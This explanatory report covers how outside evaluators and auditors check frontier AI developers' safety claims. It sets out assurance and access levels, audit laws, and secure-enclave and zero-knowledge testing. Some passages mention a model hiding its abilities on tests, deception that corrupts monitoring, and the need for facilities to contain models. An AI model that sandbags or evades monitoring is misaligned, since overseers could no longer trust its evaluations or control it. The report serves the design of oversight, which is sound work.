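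Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also unusual. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the project looks more like contract work than independent assessment. The project may well make models safer, but outsiders should not count it as a check on OpenAI's claims as they might METR's or Apollo's work.

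Even an evaluator that refuses all payment needs access, which the company can usually withdraw. Companies could once quietly stop inviting a critic. That would be harder now because Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly named their evaluators, so people would notice if one left. The letter's proposal for funding that continues after an unflattering report would help with money, but only a law or a long contract could guarantee access.

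Finally, a company can let an evaluator publish everything and then ignore the findings. Apollo warns in its principles that embedded evaluations may achieve little if they don't influence development decisions. The terms that Transluce lists let it take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the board's committee, but they don't oblige OpenAI to delay or change a model because of Transluce's findings.

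One argument for leaving the decision with the company is that a veto for evaluators could blur who was to blame if something went wrong. Anthropic says that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. A regulator is better placed than an evaluator to force a change. The EU's AI Office, for example, receives evaluators' available reports under the Code and can order changes. An evaluator's finding could therefore have consequences even if the company disagreed with it, provided the evaluator's contract let the full report reach the Office.

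## Proposals for audits and for tests that keep models and questions secret

METR, Apollo and Transluce each negotiated their own terms with Anthropic or OpenAI, so what an embedded evaluator may see and publish varies by agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing these one-off deals with a profession that has common rules, partly modelled on financial auditing. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes these audits. Several of his co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain work if companies adopted the idea.

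An auditor in this sense verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information", so a test run through an ordinary account would not count as an audit.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give the wrong impression of the rest of the company. A company's main product may be well controlled while an internal research model has far broader permissions. Staff may also relax a filter or add a tool the week after a test. And if someone steals the weights, they can run the model without the public product's filters.

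### Four levels of assurance

Audits can be quick or exhaustive. Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) so that readers know how thorough an audit was.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with filters off if needed; a little internal information | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
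| AAL-2 | Months; a partial view of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's own capability tests, and the company followed its release rules | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years; full access to every model; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
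| AAL-4 | Continuous access; hardware checks; tamper-evident logs; surprise inspections by several teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The levels measure confidence in the conclusion, whatever the conclusion is. An auditor could reach AAL-3 and report, with high confidence, that a company's safeguards are poor.

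For claims about dangerous capabilities, the most useful step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. An auditor at AAL-1 mostly relies on the company's account of how it ran its own tests, while an auditor at AAL-2 repeats a sample of those tests and should be able to notice if the company reported only its favourable results.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

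The cost estimates carry "very high uncertainty", but $1 million is about half the cost of the laboratory trial with novices and 0.1% of the $1 billion that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend on evaluation. The shortage of qualified people is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost.

### Three levels of access, applied to one score

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, address the narrower question of what companies should give outside evaluators. They consider access to the model, information about it and time separately, because a company can give a lot of one and little of another. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week.

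They then define three access levels:

- **AL1, "black-box"**: the evaluator sends requests and reads the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and gets minimal information about the model.
- **AL2, "grey-box"**: the evaluator also sees some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and gets substantial information.
- **AL3, "white-box"**: the evaluator can examine all the internals and train the model further, and gets comprehensive information.

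Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL2 for significant jumps in capability. AL3 might suit a model that is a step change, or a release that depends on the test result. They believe the levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice, though the Code doesn't say what each standard requires.

One of GPT-6 Astra's biology scores shows what each level adds. Astra scored 63.33% if refusals count as failures and 90% if they count as successes, so it refused about 27% of the questions. It got 86% of the others right. To reach the 80% threshold, it needed to get only 62.5% of the refused questions right, so it would probably have passed if it had answered them, unless they were mainly the hardest ones.

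An evaluator with AL1 (black-box) access could settle this if OpenAI supplied a helpful-only version of the model, which Charnock and colleagues include in that level of access. The evaluator would ask that version all the questions again and get a single score.

With AL2, the evaluator could see whether the model strongly favoured its answers or nearly chose others, which would make the score less dependent on luck. Information about the training data might show that the questions had leaked, and OpenAI's internal results might include a run that scored higher.

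With AL3, the evaluator could train the model on similar questions, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and see how much the score rose. That would matter most if the helpful-only version had scored, say, 70%. One good black-box test may be enough to confirm that a model passes a threshold, but confirming that it is below the threshold requires much deeper access.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, complain that black-box testing mostly amounts to "asking a machine whether it is safe". That is unfair to capability tests, since a model can't answer hard virology questions correctly without some knowledge of virology. The complaint is stronger when a model does badly, because it may be hiding its abilities. Tlaie and Farrell hope that inspecting a model's internals will reveal hidden abilities, but they acknowledge that even developers have limited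 insight into how their models work.

### The industry's narrower view

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sees a more modest role for outsiders. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three uses for them. They can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning. They can test the same safety claim with their own methods. They can also provide expertise the developer lacks, for instance by designing a biology test. This third use adds to the evidence but doesn't check anyone's claim.

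The Forum suggests reproducing the results that matter most, such as a score just below a danger threshold. It says this is hard because an outsider needs a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, some of which may be dangerous or commercially sensitive. It adds that few organisations can do the work and that no technical standards exist for it.

The Forum disagrees with Brundage and colleagues mainly over who controls the inquiry. Under the Forum's proposal, developers decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders, and provide "only the minimum information necessary". Brundage and colleagues would let auditors widen the inquiry when something looks wrong. They would also have auditors count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditors do.

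The Forum would also let a developer's own staff carry out some open-ended assessments if those staff are independent enough of the team whose work they examine. Brundage and colleagues regard internal auditors as too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance.

### How far the comparison with financial auditing holds

Financial auditing shows that secrecy alone does not make outside checking impossible. Accountants routinely read companies' most sensitive records under confidentiality rules and publish conclusions that investors rely on.

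But financial auditors have two advantages that AI auditors lack. One is settled standards for what a company must report and how. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no accepted criteria that are detailed enough. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. For example, an auditor who confirms that a model scored 58% on a virology test still doesn't know how much more dangerous the model makes a novice.

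Financial auditors can also check many of a company's records against records kept outside it. If a company says it has money in a bank, the auditor can ask the bank. No outside party keeps a record of every test an AI developer has run. The closest equivalent is compute accounting, in which an auditor compares the computing power a company used with the training and testing it has disclosed. A large gap could point to a hidden model. Brundage and colleagues say this is technically hard, and a few extra test runs would be much easier to hide than the training of a new model.

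Even with these advantages, financial auditors have missed enormous frauds, sometimes because they didn't pursue evidence they could have obtained. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion turned out to be missing. Its auditor had accepted the money as real and for years did not ask the bank directly, although it could have.

Brundage and colleagues blame such failures partly on auditors' dependence on a few large clients. They note that under accounting rules, a client often counts as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. Such a limit would not have caught the most famous case, that of the American energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, only around 1% of the firm's revenue, but the fees mattered far more to the local office and partners who handled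 the account. AI evaluators are in a weaker position, since a small non-profit with three or four possible clients would find even a 15% limit hard to meet.

Safety auditing has failed in similar ways. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as an example of what can happen when regulators let a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

#### Who would pay

The simplest arrangement is for the company to pay its auditor, as in finance. Under the safeguards Brundage and colleagues propose, the fee could not depend on the findings, lead auditors could not own shares in the company, and people who moved between the company and the auditor would have to wait before working on an audit. An official body would also inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, as a US board has done for accountants since the Enron scandal.

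They doubt that this would stop auditors from worrying about the next contract. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditors. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, before the industry got used to companies choosing and paying their own auditors.

### Laws and pledges since January

In the White House accord of 29 September, companies promised to work with an "independent external auditor" and to have a board committee review the reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. The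 dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January, so the companies may choose their auditors before settling what the auditors will check.

A law signed in Illinois on 6 July requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first such requirement in any American state. The law also contains rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers. The article also describes two new California laws. One sets up working groups to write standards for auditors. The other creates a state register and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia is studying whether to license auditors.

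Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's internal controls work. In Illinois, the auditor confirms that a company complied with its own safety framework, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Neither the accord nor the Illinois law is aimed mainly at capability claims, so an auditor could confirm that OpenAI ran every test its policy requires without deciding whether GPT-6 Astra deserves its "Critical" rating. A company with an undemanding policy would also pass more easily.

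NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) objected that companies would face penalties of up to $3 million even though no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods exist for these audits. NetChoice represents technology companies, which have an interest in avoiding the requirement, but Brundage and colleagues describe the field in much the same way. They conclude that the standards need to be built quickly, while NetChoice treats their absence as a reason to reject the mandate. If Illinois had delayed the law until standards existed, auditors might have had little reason to develop them.

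Weak audits could do harm as well as waste money. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. For example, a company might use a favourable but shallow audit to defend itself in court. Brundage and colleagues present help with legal defence as one benefit of rigorous audits, but they oppose giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for superficial audits.

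In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes AVERI as a think tank that plans some pilot audits but is "not trying to be the auditors exactly". It has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

### Running a secret test on a secret model

Audits rely on people to keep secrets. A technical alternative is to let a computer run the test so that the developer never sees the questions and the evaluator never holds the model. This uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip's memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A virology test might work like this:

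1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that loads a model, asks it questions, marks the answers and releases only the score. Both sides inspect the code.
2. The chip loads the program into the enclave and computes its hash, the kind of fingerprint Anthropic used for its unpublished software flaws.
3. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. This signed statement is called an attestation. Both sides use it to check that the enclave contains the program they agreed on.
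4. The developer sends the model and the evaluator sends the questions, each encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
5. The program runs the test. The chip then signs a short statement with the score, the hash of the model and the hash of the question set.
6. The enclave erases the model, the questions and the answers.

The signature is evidence that a genuine chip ran the agreed program on that exact model and those exact questions, and got that score. Readers no longer have to trust the developer or the evaluator to report the score honestly, but they do have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken into the enclave. Researchers have broken into several earlier designs. When the evaluator retires the questions and publishes them, anyone can use the hashes to confirm that they are the ones the model answered.

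Releasing only the score prevents evaluators from reading what the model did, which is how they often find mistakes. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from 13 hours to 6 after people looked at the successful runs. A fully sealed test would have produced the 13-hour estimate with a valid signature. The two sides could agree to let the evaluator read a random sample of the answers, though this would reveal more about the model.

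The method suits multiple-choice questions best. If an AI judge marks the answers, the judge also has to run inside the protected environment. A cyber range would be much harder to protect this way, since the environment would have to contain a whole simulated network along with the model's tools.

Pilots have been small. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested the approach with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. A leading model is too big for one chip. Amazon's Ergo has 598 billion parameters, which would take up about 598 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model would need at least eight chips, which would all have to be protected and exchange encrypted data. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone involved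 has to be online at the same time, which is inconvenient.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing beyond the truth of a statement, removes the need to trust a chip.

Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they differ. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back and secretly either swaps them or doesn't. He shows them again, and Ana says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. If they repeat the test 20 times, her chance of guessing correctly every time is about one in a million. So if she gets all 20 right, Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

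Cryptographers can similarly check a calculation, such as the huge number of additions and multiplications involved in running an AI model. The developer first publishes a hash of the model's weights. It then runs the test and encodes the whole calculation so that any false step would almost certainly show up in a few random checks. The result is a proof that a model with that hash got a certain score on certain questions. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

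A proof of this kind protects the model better than it protects the test, because the developer has to know the questions to run the model on them. If the developer publishes the hash before receiving the questions, it can't have trained that version of the model on them. But the evaluator can't safely reuse the questions for the next model, and few specialists are available to write new ones. An enclave avoids this problem by keeping both the model and the questions secret.

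The greater obstacle is the amount of computing required. The smaller gpt-oss model uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token, so each token takes roughly 7 billion additions and multiplications. If each of the 322 virology questions took 1,000 tokens, the proof would have to cover about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. A single cyber-range run with 100 million tokens would involve about 7 × 10¹⁷. Producing the proof takes far more computing than the original calculation, and the leading models are much larger than this one. Brundage and colleagues say the technique needs more research before it is efficient enough to use in practice at scale. The current work they mention concerns properties such as privacy and fairness, not dangerous capabilities.

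#### Proving that an exploit exists

The same mathematics could help with claims about software flaws. Someone could prove, for example, that they know an input that makes a particular version of a program write to memory it should not touch. The proof covers each step of the program's run on the secret input but reveals only that the forbidden event happened. Cryptographers have produced such proofs for known flaws in real programs, including Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that became public in 2014.

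Such a proof would have made Anthropic's claims of April 2026 much stronger. It would have established at once that Anthropic had an input that triggered the flaw, whereas a hash commitment could conceal an empty file. But the proof has to identify the program, so attackers would learn where to look. It also covers only the conditions in the statement being proved. If the simulated program lacked a browser's sandbox, as in Anthropic's Firefox test, the proof would not show whether an attack would work on a real user's computer. It could not show that a model had found the flaw without human help, either.

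### What a valid proof leaves open

A signed score or a zero-knowledge proof can establish that a calculation happened as described, but not that it was worth doing. If a fifth of the answers in a test's key are wrong, the proof will still confirm the score based on that key.

The same goes for elicitation. A developer could give its model too few tokens to finish a cyber range and then publish a valid proof that the model failed. Readers would need to know the token budget and harness, and would still have to judge whether a determined attacker could get better results.

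A developer could also run a test many times and publish only the result it liked. If a model succeeds in 30% of its runs, a developer that wants it to look safe will soon get a real failure it can publish. The agreed program could prevent this by counting every run and including the total in the signed statement, as long as the developer couldn't reset the count by starting a new copy of the program.

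Finally, the tested model may not be the one the public uses. The hash identifies the tested weights, but customers of an online service see only the answers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors at AAL-2 to compare the statistical patterns in the two models' outputs, and they say the limits of such methods need more study. A model with the same weights can also behave differently if the company changes the filters, instructions or tools around it. To prove that the same model is in use, the company would have to run its public service in enclaves too, or attach a proof to each answer. Either would be far more expensive than a single test.

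### The security risks of outside access

Until these techniques can handle the largest models, thorough testing will require giving outsiders access to them. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, held three workshops in late 2025 on how to do this safely, in a project supported by Google. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on the views of 39 experts, some of them from AI companies and evaluators. It describes a stalemate in which developers restrict access because they fear leaks, and evaluators lack the information they need to do good work.

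Hurel and colleagues list seven risks. Someone could steal the model, reconstruct its capabilities, tamper with it or learn how to get around its safeguards. An evaluator could expose confidential material by accident or lose a password to an attacker, and access could stay open after the work ends. Any of these could lead to someone using the model as a weapon. The framework rates how severe each risk is for six kinds of access, from simple queries to the company's computing infrastructure, so that a developer can match the precautions to the test.

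Some of the dangers are not obvious. Charnock and colleagues point out that the word probabilities an evaluator sees at AL2 can reveal a model's size and design. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a real cyberattack. An evaluator that works for several developers might unintentionally pass one developer's ideas to another.

Most of the proposed precautions are ordinary security practice. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time, and planning for an eventual break-in, with responsibility divided between developers and evaluators. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that close automatically and records of every file an evaluator opens. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the company's premises or on monitored computers. They compare this to the "clean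 rooms" that companies use before a merger, where a small team can study a rival's secrets but takes no part in decisions that could exploit them.

When evaluators work on the company's premises, the model's weights stay there, but the company has more chances to watch the evaluators and learn the test questions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure testing environments that also stop the company from observing or influencing the tests. Since the accidents at AISI and Irregular in the summer of 2026, secure facilities also have to contain the model as well as prevent theft.

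Several evaluators could share one secure facility, perhaps run by a government institute, so developers would have to approve the security of only one site. But a site that held helpful-only versions of several companies' best models would be a very attractive target for a hostile state.
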